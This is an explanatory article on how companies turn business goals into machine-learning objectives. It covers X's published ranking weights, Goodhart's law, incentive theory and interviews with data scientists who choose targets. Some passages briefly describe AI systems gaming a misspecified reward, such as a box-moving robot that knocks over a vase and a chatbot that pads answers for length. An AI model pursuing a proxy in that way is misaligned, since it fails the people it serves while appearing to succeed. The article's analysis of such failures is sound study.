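# Who writes the objective for machine learning in business, and how it goes wrong

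## From a business goal to the number a model maximises

Machine learning is software that finds patterns in past records and applies them to new cases. Companies use it to rank posts and products, pick out patients for extra care, set prices and answer customers. Each system has an objective, which is the quantity its builders designed it to make as large or as small as possible. This may be the number of comments and shares for a feed of posts, or the week's profit for a pricing system. People choose the objective, and the system then pushes that quantity up or down whether or not it still reflects what they wanted.

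A company's goals are usually vaguer than anything software can count, and progress towards them takes longer to observe. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, described this problem for social media in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A platform may care about advertising revenue, returning users and perhaps civic aims, but nobody has a good way to connect a decision about a single post to any of these. Platforms use engagement instead, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent, which is useful because it is available immediately for every post in the feed. Engagement is a proxy metric, a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for one that is not. Misspecification is the gap between the objective as written and what its owners, or the people it affects, want.

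### The chain of choices

Several decisions lie between a business goal and the number a model maximises. Suppose a company that sells subscriptions to a news app wants more revenue from them. Executives usually set this kind of goal, and they often attach a north star metric, the long-term outcome the company says it cares about most, such as retention or yearly revenue. Suppose they pick the share of subscribers who still pay after twelve months. This metric is sensible, but it is of little use to a team that redesigns the home screen in March, because the team would have to wait until the next March to see the effect.

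So a product manager, who decides what a product should do and for whom, gives the team a nearer target. This is a key performance indicator (KPI), a number a company uses to judge a team or product. For the home screen, it might be the number of days a week a subscriber opens the app.

The team then tries out its ideas in A/B tests, experiments that randomly assign users to two versions of a product. Most changes move a dozen metrics at once, some up and some down, so someone, commonly a data scientist, has to choose beforehand a single metric for judging whether the experiment succeeded. This metric is called the overall evaluation criterion (OEC), and here it could be articles read per user over two weeks. Experiments also have guardrail metrics, such as cancellations and app loading time, which must not worsen beyond a set limit whatever happens to the OEC.

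A two-week test will pass a change that attracts readers for two weeks but tires them after a few months. To catch such a change, a company can keep a holdout, a group of users who go without the change for a long time, to measure its lasting effect. If the change is good, the holdout costs the company money because some customers do not get it, which is one reason to expect companies to use holdouts sparingly.

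Work on the model begins when an engineer or data scientist picks the target variable, or label, which is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. For news articles, the label could be a click on the headline or reading to the last paragraph, and models trained on these two labels will rank the same articles differently. Some systems instead learn by acting and observing the results. Training pushes these systems to increase a reward, which is the score they receive for an action. A pricing system's reward might be the day's profit, and a customer-service chatbot's might be the customer's rating. Finally, if a model predicts several actions, someone must decide how much each is worth.

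| Step | Who usually decides | In the news app | One way to get it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business goal | Executives | More subscription revenue | Making it hard to cancel also brings in revenue |
| North star metric | Executives | Subscribers still paying after a year | It includes people who forgot they subscribe |
| KPI | Product manager | Days a week with the app open | A flood of notifications raises it |
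| OEC and guardrails | Data scientist, with the product manager | Articles read in two weeks; cancellations | The harm takes longer than two weeks |
| Label or reward | Engineer, data scientist or outside vendor | A click on a headline | Misleading headlines earn clicks |
| Weights | Engineer and product manager | Points for a click, a finished article, a share | One action swamps the rest |

The division of labour differs from firm to firm, and in a small one the same person may do most of the jobs in the middle column. Companies that buy a system from a vendor also adopt the vendor's choices. A hospital that buys a risk score, for example, gets the label the score was built to predict, possibly without ever having discussed it. A wrong choice can be made at any row, and good work in the rows below does not correct it. If headline clicks are the wrong target, predicting them more accurately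 does not fix the problem.

### The value model

The last row of the table deserves a closer look, because it is the place where a business judgement turns into arithmetic. A value model is the formula that multiplies predicted user actions by weights and adds them into one ranking score:

score = Σ weight × P(action)

P(action) is the predicted probability that this user will take that action on this post. The weight is a number that somebody set. Σ means adding up the products over all the actions. The feed then shows posts from the highest score to the lowest.

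Suppose a team scores posts by their likes and comments. Post A is pleasant and gets likes, while post B is more argumentative. The team first gives 1 point for a like and 5 for a comment, then later raises the comment to 30.

| | P(like) | P(comment) | Score, weights 1 and 5 | Score, weights 1 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

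Under the earlier weights A comes out ahead, and under the later ones B does. The turning point is easy to find. A leads by 0.15 on likes and B leads by 0.010 on comments, so the two posts tie when a comment is worth 0.15 / 0.010 = 15 likes. Above 15, B wins. No prediction changed anywhere in this, and a check of the model's accuracy would turn up nothing, before or after. (The probabilities are generous. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok.)

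Only the ratios between weights matter for the order. Multiply every weight by ten and the feed stays as it was.

This form is a compromise between hand-written rules and machine learning. In 2010 Facebook ordered its feed with a formula called EdgeRank. Narayanan recounts that engineers set nearly everything in it by hand, including how close a user was to the person posting and how much a photo counted against plain text. When platforms adopted machine learning, models took over predicting what each user would do, but people still set the weights on the different actions. Facebook's later point system for "meaningful social interactions" also worked this way.

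### The weights that X published

X, formerly Twitter, is the best source of real weights because it has published them twice. On 31 March 2023, Twitter released the code of its recommendation system. Narayanan explained in a second piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute that engineers change the weights too often to keep them in the code, so Twitter published them separately. By his account, no major platform had released its engagement formula before.

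*How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a walk-through of that release, reports that a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, which makes a reply worth 27 likes. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, puts a reply at 27 retweets, which would be twice as much because a retweet is worth two likes. Both may have been correct when written, as Narayanan noted that the file had already changed once since the release. According to *X just open sourced its algorithm*, a reply that drew a response from the post's author had a weight of 75, and a report to the moderators had a weight of roughly −369.

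The next release, on 20 January 2026, was less open on this point. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade site, listed 15 actions that the new model predicts for each pairing of user and post. Eleven count in a post's favour: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking, visiting the author's profile, viewing a video, opening a photo, sharing, spending time on the post, and following the author. The other four are marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. These carry negative weights, which lower the ranking of posts the user would probably reject. X gave no value for any of the 15 weights, so outsiders could see that a reply raises a post's score and a block lowers it, but not by how much. Researchers who spoke to Engadget for *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) thought the code was of little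 use to anyone trying to understand how X works.

X updated the code on 15 May, according to *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026). It published the production weights on 13 August, nearly seven months after first releasing the code. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported for a Russian security site that X added a configuration with the working values that day. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, also reported that the release included the parameters for the different signals.

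Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, passed on the main positive values from a Business Insider analysis. Copying a post's link has a weight of about 20; a reply, a quote or a share by direct message about 5; a follow about 4; a repost about 1; a like 0.5. Set beside the 2023 figures, the large change is in replies:

| Action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
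| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Report | about −369 | −234 |

The two formulas rank posts A and B from the worked example differently when a reply replaces the comment and every other action is left out. In 2023 a reply was worth 27 likes, well over the turning point of 15, and B scores higher, by 0.295 to 0.235. In August 2026 a reply is worth ten likes, and A scores higher, by 0.150 to 0.125. This fits a remark by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, reported in 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds*. He confirmed that the ranking had once favoured replies and said it no longer did. However, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the August code, describes a bonus of 15 on the reply weight for original posts by people who follow each other. For those posts a reply has a weight of 20, equal to 40 likes,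 and B scores higher again.

According to the blog, the weights multiply the predicted probabilities of actions, not counts of past actions. Comments in X's code explain that the weights also compensate for how rare an action is. Few people copy links, so without a large weight that prediction would barely affect the score. The weights are therefore not a reliable ranking of what the company values, though Hutchinson's article comes close to treating them as one when it says a copied link "equates to 40 times the value of a like". Nor does one report "cancel" 468 likes, as was claimed after the release, because the negative weight multiplies the probability of a report. Post A, for example, has a score of 0.150, which would fall to zero if the model predicted a 0.064% chance, or about one in 1,560, that this viewer would report it.

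X then adjusts the sum. It multiplies the score of a second post by the same author by 0.625 and of a third by about 0.44, and cuts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by a quarter. The sum itself now includes time spent on a post, at 0.004 a second. The 2023 formula apparently had no such term, and Narayanan had welcomed its absence because people cannot help staring at things they would never choose to share. The term is small, since at August's weights it takes 125 seconds on a post to match a like predicted with certainty.

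It looks very much as if someone has been adjusting the weights in X's system by hand since August. X's documentation says the company eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, which may be true of the inputs. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on each release, the user Mick gives the weight of "not interested" as −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in the latest code. The first two increases in the penalty are exactly 10% each. Over the same months the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to about 79, even though someone following its weight alone would see a 29% increase.

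Even this openness has limits. Outsiders cannot confirm that the servers use the published numbers, and Mick found at least one switch in the ranking that the public code leaves out. Reach also cannot be predicted from the weights alone. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by two to four, but Narayanan warned that the gain in audience could be smaller or larger than that, because it depends on how users react and how the system then learns from them. Only the company's own A/B tests could measure the actual gain.

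### Three different failures

People who complain that a system "optimises for the wrong thing" may mean any of three things, and the remedies have little in common.

Sometimes the proxy measures the wrong thing from the start. Narayanan's example is the advertisement that shows earwax or toenail fungus. Advertising systems are designed to maximise clicks, and hardly anyone clicks on any advertisement, so if one person in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the advertisement counts as a success. The people who recoil and leave the page are not counted. A better model makes the problem worse because it finds the curious people more reliably, so the solution is to train the model on a different label.

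A correct metric pushed too far is harder to spot, because the metric worked when the company chose it. A reply on X is a fair sign that a post started a conversation, as long as nobody is writing to get replies. Once replies earn points, some authors will fish for them. In November 2026 X added labels for posts that press readers to reply, share or click. X says that a post labelled for reply-fishing gets no credit for predicted replies; Mick could not confirm that this rule was live but guessed that it was. X still valued replies, and one between mutual followers kept its 20 points, but it needed a limit on how far the number could be chased. A guardrail metric also provides such a limit.

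An objective can also serve its owner and harm others, even when the measurement is perfect. A pricing system may measure profit to the penny and maximise it by charging customers more. Twitter's boost for paying subscribers was a milder case, and some would call it a fair trade. It made the subscription worth more, but it pushed other people's posts down, since a feed has only so many places near the top. A new label or a longer experiment won't correct this kind of problem, because the objective already gives the owner what it wants. Change has to come from customers who leave, from a regulator, or from an owner who chooses a different goal.

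A real case can move from one class to another. An advertising network that mistakes the fungus clicks for genuine interest has a bad proxy. If it then learns what the clicks are but carries on because advertisers pay by the click, it is still harming readers and publishers, though it no longer has a measurement problem.

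## What theory predicts when a proxy is optimised

The trouble with proxies is older than machine learning. *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, a 1975 article by the management scholar Steven Kerr, describes organisations that want one kind of behaviour but reward another. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but promote people for their research. Kerr assumes that people find out what earns a reward and put their effort there, and that organisations prefer to reward what they can see and count. People will therefore neglect whatever is hard to count, even if they are honest and hard-working and everyone agrees that it matters.

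Kerr gave examples but no formal model, so a manager cannot use the article to work out when a reward starts to do more harm than good. Later work in economics and computer science makes this possible, but only under assumptions that a real company may not meet.

### Rewarding the measurable part of a job

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer whose worker has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The more attention the worker gives to one task, the harder it becomes to attend to the others. A bonus for one task makes the worker try harder, but it also shifts their attention to that task and away from the rest. Their main example is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills in the exam.

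Suppose a school can measure basic skills exactly and cannot measure higher-order thinking at all. In the model, the best bonus for each extra unit of measured work is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is what an extra unit of measured work is worth to the school, and B₂ is what an extra unit of unmeasured work is worth. The fraction is the amount of unmeasured work the teacher drops for each extra unit of measured work, and it depends on the teacher's costs of effort. If an hour of drill is worth 3 and displaces half an hour of other teaching worth 4 an hour, the bonus should be 1, not 3. If it displaces a full hour, the bonus should be negative. Noisy measurement shrinks the bonus further when the teacher dislikes risk.

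In their most striking result, a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but cannot measure attention to detail, without which the work is worthless. The builder likes working up to a point, so for a fixed wage will do a fair amount and divide the effort between speed and detail as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for speed, however small, would lead the builder to put all of that effort into speed. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the builder does not mind risk.

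Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work, so that one person does the measurable tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest. As evidence for the wider model, they cite fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90% of sales while managers of company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentive. A franchisee owns the store's future value, so has a reason to look after it. This fits the model, although other theories of ownership might also explain it.

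The model applies directly to a product team working towards a KPI. It fits a ranking system less well because there is no equivalent of the fixed wage. Software has no intrinsic motivation, and a system with no objective has no basis for ranking anything. Displacement still occurs, because a post that rises by attracting comments pushes another one down.

### One unit of effort

A small example shows how a good proxy becomes a bad one. A team divides one unit of effort between measured work m and unmeasured work q, so m + q = 1. The true value of its work is 2√m + 2√q, and the proxy is 2√m. Because of the square roots, each extra bit of effort on a task adds less value than the last.

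| Measured work m | Unmeasured work q | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 2.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.79 | 2.68 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Until m reaches 0.5, the team that chases the proxy also does better work. After that, the true value falls while the proxy keeps rising. Between m = 0.2 and m = 0.8, the proxy doubles but the true value ends where it began. The true value is still 2.40 at m = 0.95, so nearly half of its fall from the peak happens as m goes from 0.95 to 1.

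A careful team could easily have chosen this proxy. If the team had tested it on past records in which m varied between 0.2 and 0.5, they would have found that the proxy rose and fell with the true value.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

This pattern is one version of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about monetary policy in Britain that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* attributes the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Steele (1999) explained in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that Goodhart thought the regularity could be real, but that it depended on the institutions in force when people collected the data.

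Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated four mechanisms that this one phrase covers.

Random error alone is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. If a proxy equals the goal plus noise, the items with the highest scores are partly good and partly lucky. When the goal and the noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, an item that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is, on average, only 2 points above average on the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* says it seems the easiest to beat, because Bayesian statistics can discount each score for its expected error. Both views are partly right, because the discount removes the bias from the forecast but cannot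 identify the better players whose scores were lowered by noise.

In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range, but optimisation moves beyond that range. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. The effort example is also a case of this, since the relationship between m and true value reverses just beyond the range in the team's records.

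Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on the proxy without changing what made it informative. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' grades by altering them, but this teaches the pupils nothing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a case that might arise with a company's customer-service chatbot. Suppose longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers run longer. A system that learns to reward length will then produce longer answers that are no more useful.

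Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. According to a possibly untrue story, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and some people began to breed them. People who write posts on X to attract replies do much the same. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) extended the law to systems such as credit scoring, where people can alter the data a model uses to judge them. It found that statisticians who ignore the costs of this manipulation build models that are worse for society.

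In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the effect of optimising a proxy depends on the tails of the gap between the measure and the goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. Under their weak form of Goodhart's law, pushing the measure further is useless, and under the strong form it is harmful. Long tails make harm more likely. This is a problem for a feed that picks a handful of posts from millions, because a rare post whose score is far too high has a good chance of being among them.

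### Objectives as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) concludes that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". It argues that even better engineers would usually fail to write down the whole goal, for reasons that lawyers and economists know from contracts. A complete contract would set out what each party owes in every possible circumstance. People do not write such contracts because they cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and courts cannot verify some of the things that matter. The designer of a reward faces the same limits, and for some goals nobody knows how to write a reward that a system can learn from. Companies may also leave an objective rough on purpose and plan to revise it once they know more, as parties to a contract sometimes plan to renegotiate.

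Contracts between people mostly work despite their gaps, because law and custom fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, knowing that breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot with a reward for moving boxes and no penalty for breaking vases will knock the vase over. Today's language models can often work out that the vase should not be broken, but a value model cannot use such knowledge unless somebody adds a term for it.

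The paper takes two remedies from economics. The first follows from the multitask model, in which a designer may do better to weaken or omit the reward for something measurable when other important outcomes have no reward. The second is to "sell the firm to the agent", which for a person means owning the business and keeping its profits. For Facebook's feed, it would mean an objective that includes everything users, advertisers and others value. This is useful as a diagnosis but leaves designers with the original problem, because nobody has those values in a form that software can count.

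### What happens to the features left out

If some omissions are inevitable, it matters how much damage they can do. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L features that people want more of, but limited resources. The system's objective includes only J of these features, where J is less than L. The system keeps improving this objective indefinitely, and nobody changes it.

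If such a system settles, every feature omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were still above that level, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, and get a higher score, so it would not have finished optimising.

A low value may still be tolerable if it cannot keep falling. Their main theorem requires two conditions to guarantee disaster, meaning that overall value eventually drops below any given level. First, for every level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be compact. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which tends to happen when each feature matters less the more of it there is. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. The effort example does not meet the second condition,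 because q cannot go below zero. The team does worse, but the true value never drops below 2.00.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a content feed with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. A system that maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, the feed started with plenty of diversity and well-being. Overall value rose at first, then fell below its starting point, whichever two features the objective counted.

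The theorem assumes that the objective stays fixed, but companies change theirs, as X has with its weights. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that such changes can prevent the loss. At each point, the objective should count the features where a small increase adds the most value per unit of resources. In the effort example, this value is 1/√m for measured work and 1/√q for unmeasured work. At m = 0.2 the values are 2.24 and 1.12, so the team is right to push measured work. They are equal at m = 0.5, and beyond that the team should switch to unmeasured work. The guarantee holds only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. It also requires someone to know which feature currently matters most, but the company chose a proxy because it could not measure them all.

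The paper's other remedy is to hold the omitted features constant while the system optimises the rest. Guardrail metrics are a practical version of this, but a company can set one only for a feature it has thought of and can measure.

An objective can also do harm by counting something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward that gives credit for a step towards the goal as well as for the goal itself, as a company does when it treats a KPI as valuable in its own right. In the paper's example, the agent receives a large reward M for reaching the goal but must then spend a very long time in a state with no reward. If the intermediate step is mistakenly credited with a twentieth of M, the agent scores higher by staying at that step forever than by reaching the goal. Its true reward is then −1 in every period.

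### Users who click on what they do not want

So far the goal has been clear, even when nobody could measure it. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) consider a platform operator who sincerely wants to make users happy and looks at their behaviour to find out how. They compare the operator to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped someone would take them away.

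Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a considered self, and treats the considered self's preferences as the user's real ones. After each item in a feed, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, which the paper calls "moreishness", and the user then carries on without thinking. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. It remains interested after each item with probability s. While the interest lasts, an item is worth v on average. Each item also costs W, the value of spending that time elsewhere. The averages per visit are

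items = 1/(1 − s) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − s) − W × p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the visit that the considered self wants, and the second covers the overrun. With W = 1 and v = 1.6, the formulas give:

| Feed | p | s | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 3 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
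| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 4.8 |

Visits to the last two feeds are equally long, so a platform that measures only length cannot tell the feeds apart, even though one gives users a great deal and the other gives them no more than they could have had elsewhere. If p rises slightly further, a visit becomes worth less than staying away, and users quit abruptly. A platform that raised p step by step would see engagement climb until that point. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, the feed with the highest engagement leaves users with exactly zero welfare.

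Moreishness is not always harmful in the model, since content that appeals to the impulsive self may also be worth more to the considered one. Engagement can also mislead when nobody watches on impulse. For example, a long series of instructional videos can hold people longer than one short video that answers their question. Engagement works well as a proxy when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. To check these conditions, a platform needs other information, such as surveys or how users respond when it suggests a break. If many leave immediately, impulse was probably keeping them there.

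In this model the content changes but the users do not. Lerman argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) that the real situation is worse. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so systems learn them better, show people more content that triggers such reactions, and then train on the resulting behaviour. The argument is conceptual and includes no new measurements of how strong this loop is.

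### Whether customers' exit corrects the objective

Competition could remove the bad objectives in these models, because a company loses money when its users leave for rivals, but large platforms hardly meet the conditions that economic theory sets for this argument. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss the theory, which says that voluntary trade in a perfectly competitive and complete market leads to an outcome where nobody can gain without someone else losing. This requires that everyone has the same information, that nobody has market power, and that trade covers effects on third parties.

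In the model of impulsive users, the ability to leave still limits how long the platform can make visits. A better rival raises W, the value of time elsewhere. If W rises from 1 to 1.2 in the table's original feed, the highest p that users will tolerate falls from 0.75 to 0.625, and the longest possible visit falls from 8 items to about 6.7. But competition does not make the platform choose the best feed, because users stay as long as a visit is worth anything more than the alternative. And if every rival also maximises the length of visits, none of them gives users much more than they could get offline, so W barely rises.

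The reply is stronger when users differ, because those with better alternatives leave early. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform track how many people visit as well as how long they stay. Longer visits by fewer people are a warning that moreishness is rising. The warning gives a company time to correct its objective before most users have left, provided that it counts the people who stopped coming. It also depends on users knowing how a visit will affect them, which the model assumes.

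When an objective omits a feature, exit helps only if the people harmed can notice the harm and leave. Subscribers to a news app can cancel if the articles get worse, and a company that tracks cancellations will find out. But people who never use a feed cannot cancel it when it harms their community. A patient may not know that a hospital uses a risk score, let alone which label its builders chose.

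### Which side of the peak

A company cannot use any of these results to tell how close it is to trouble. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that harm comes "eventually", which could mean within a week or after the product has ceased to exist. A platform cannot observe p, s or v directly. The case for paying no bonus depends on an unmeasured task being essential, and a manager may be unsure whether it is. The theorems are correct, but how often real companies meet their conditions is an empirical question.

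In the effort example, pushing harder would raise the proxy for both a team at m = 0.3 and a team at m = 0.7, but it would improve the first team's product and make the second team's worse. To tell which team was which, someone would have to measure the work that the proxy leaves out.

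## Interviews, fieldwork and surveys with the people who choose targets

Researchers who have watched or interviewed people at work report that several people choose the target over weeks or months, and often change it because the data for their first choice does not exist. The theory instead assumes that a single designer writes down an objective.

Passi and Barocas (2019) give the most detailed account in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. One of them worked as a data scientist from June to November 2017 at a large American e-commerce and media company, which they call DataVector. While there, the researcher also interviewed data scientists, analysts, managers and executives, conducting more than 50 interviews in all. DataVector's central data science team had eight to eleven members and worked for the many companies that DataVector owned.

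### How "lead quality" became a credit score

One of these companies, CarCorp (all names are pseudonyms), sold leads to car dealers. A lead was a file on someone who wanted a car loan but had a credit score between 300 and 600, or hardly any credit history. Brian, a project manager, wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. His colleagues disagreed about what quality meant. Some looked at the person's salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and they narrowed this to whether the person could get a loan.

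Dealers approve loans by different rules, so one dealer may approve a person whom another rejects. The business and data science teams therefore decided to predict which dealer was most likely to finance each lead. For this they needed dealers' past decisions. CarCorp had processed close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told it whom they had approved, because they gained little by doing so. The data scientists checked the records and concluded that they could not match leads to dealers. They told the business team to invest in collecting dealers' decisions, and both teams looked for a target they could build from existing data.

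Credit scores seemed promising, but American law barred CarCorp from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent. Some of its suppliers gave a range instead, such as 476 to 525, for about a tenth of the leads. Analysts already knew that these ranges improved their predictions of who would get a loan, so the business team asked whether machine learning could predict the range for the other leads.

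But suppliers divided the scale at different points, so one supplier's 476–525 overlapped another's 451–500. While Alex, the data scientist on the project, was trying to reconcile the ranges, the business analysts suggested using only two classes, above 500 and below it, because according to market research and word of mouth, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of a loan. This worked for most of the ranges but not for 476–525, which straddled the line and contained a lot of leads. Alex's models were at best slightly better than a coin toss at sorting those leads into the two classes.

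Free tax statistics by postcode did not help. The credit bureau Experian sold richer data, but Alex could not tell whether it would improve the model without buying it, and the team decided against the purchase. Two months later the company halted the project.

| Target | Who proposed it | Why it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Better leads, so that dealers stay | Project manager | Nobody had defined "better" |
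| Whether the person can get a loan | Business team | The answer depended on the dealer |
| Which dealer will approve the loan | Business and data science teams | Few dealers shared their decisions |
| The person's credit score range | Business team | Suppliers' ranges overlapped |
| A score above 500 | Business analysts | The model failed close to 500 |

Business staff proposed most of these targets. The data scientists' influence came mainly from saying which ones the data could not support.

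Each step was reasonable, but together they could lead far from the original goal. Four links connect a credit score above 500 to a dealer who stays with CarCorp. If each stand-in had a correlation of 0.8 with the one before, and the errors were unrelated, the last would have a correlation of only 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, with the original goal. Nobody at CarCorp measured these correlations, so the real figure could be higher or lower. Ron, a business analyst, later explained the failure by saying that people have bad credit for thousands of reasons that no dataset captures. That explains why the team could not predict credit scores, but not why the company could not find better leads, which was the original request.

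The choice of target also affected which borrowers had a chance. Under the matching version, someone with a score of 480 would go to the dealer most likely to say yes. Under the last version, a simple threshold, that person might never reach a dealer, even if dealers had financed similar people before. But matching would copy any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, while a threshold might push them to consider people they had been turning away. Passi and Barocas do not choose between the two, but they report that the team never explicitly discussed the ethics of either.

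The researchers studied one project at one company. They picked it because the work of choosing a target was especially visible in it, though they saw similar dynamics in other projects there. The model never went into use, so the case is good evidence of how a target drifts but not of what harm the drift would have done.

### What data scientists want from a target

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, looked for the same kind of improvisation in other fields. Bricolage means making do with whatever is at hand. In late 2023 they interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, for about an hour each. The interviewees described a past project and then worked through an invented one, such as predicting which students were "academically at-risk". Six of the 15 worked only in universities, so the study isn't purely about business.

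Their targets were proxies, much as some healthcare systems have used the cost of a patient's care as the label for how much care the patient needs. Guerdan and colleagues found that data scientists judged a possible target by five criteria:

- validity, or whether it captures what the team means to measure;
- predictive performance, or how accurately a model can predict it;
- simplicity, which makes it easier to explain and maintain;
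- portability, or whether it will work at other sites with other data;
- the resources it takes to build and keep up.

The interviewees were stricter about performance than about validity. One would go ahead only if the model reached an AUC of 0.7. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Nobody had a comparable cut-off for validity, which takes several kinds of evidence to judge. Interviewees decided how much imperfection to accept partly based on how much seemed to be at stake.

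When a target failed on one of the criteria, the people choosing it usually changed the target. One researcher set out to predict complications of diabetes and began with heart disease, which was hard to predict from the available blood measurements. The researcher switched to kidney function, which those measurements could predict. But some of them were closely related to the definition of the kidney outcome, so the better score may have come more from that overlap than from any ability to predict complications. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, and said a model for use in a clinic would need more care.

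Others combined several outcomes. A data scientist who wanted to measure the "academic work ethic" of new university students predicted each student's school grades from their test scores, then subtracted the predicted grades from the actual ones. A student with a predicted average of 3.4 and an actual average of 2.9 would score −0.5, a sign of poor work ethic. In a class the data scientist taught, students who scored low on this measure were more willing to copy homework, and the measure also correlated with who stayed on and graduated. This gives the measure some support, but a student who was ill or had a night job could have the same score and also drop out.

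A combined target can also fail for social reasons. A second education data scientist built a model of student "engagement" from several outcomes. Software engineers and product managers distrusted it when it contradicted their beliefs about new features they had made, and more readily accepted a single outcome as "hard data". The data scientist thought the combined measure was more valid but did not use it, so the engineers and managers had a say in the metric used to evaluate their own work.

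Copying a target or a measure of success from earlier work saves time, but it can also carry over a flaw. One company built a tool to score essays from 1 to 6 and tuned it to the field's standard measure of agreement with human markers. The tool almost never gave a 6, probably because the measure penalises errors by the square of their size, which makes 5 the safest prediction when an essay could be a 4, 5 or 6. Some students rewrote an essay 30 to 60 times trying to get a perfect score. The company then chose a measure that gave up some accuracy so that students could get a 6.

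Two more strategies involved checking a target against something better. An online maths company had proper reading test results from only a small fraction of its schools, so it trained a model to predict those results from pupils' behaviour in an early lesson and used the predictions for the other schools. In animal health, where disease labels are vague, a data scientist and a vet revised their definitions 20 to 30 times and stopped when about 10% of cases were still wrong.

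Only one of the 15 described abandoning a project because no change of target could save it. The model was meant to flag people at risk of coeliac disease among all patients at a general clinic, and it predicted test results well. The data scientist then realised that doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already looked ill, so the results revealed little about everyone else. The project had strong support inside the organisation, and the model's accuracy did not reveal the flaw. The data scientist found it because of a personal interest in biostatistics.

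Guerdan and colleagues interviewed 15 people recruited from their own professional networks, and the interviewees chose which projects to talk about. The study therefore cannot show how common any of these strategies is. It is more useful as a catalogue of what can happen, and for its finding that interviewees compromised on validity more readily than on accuracy.

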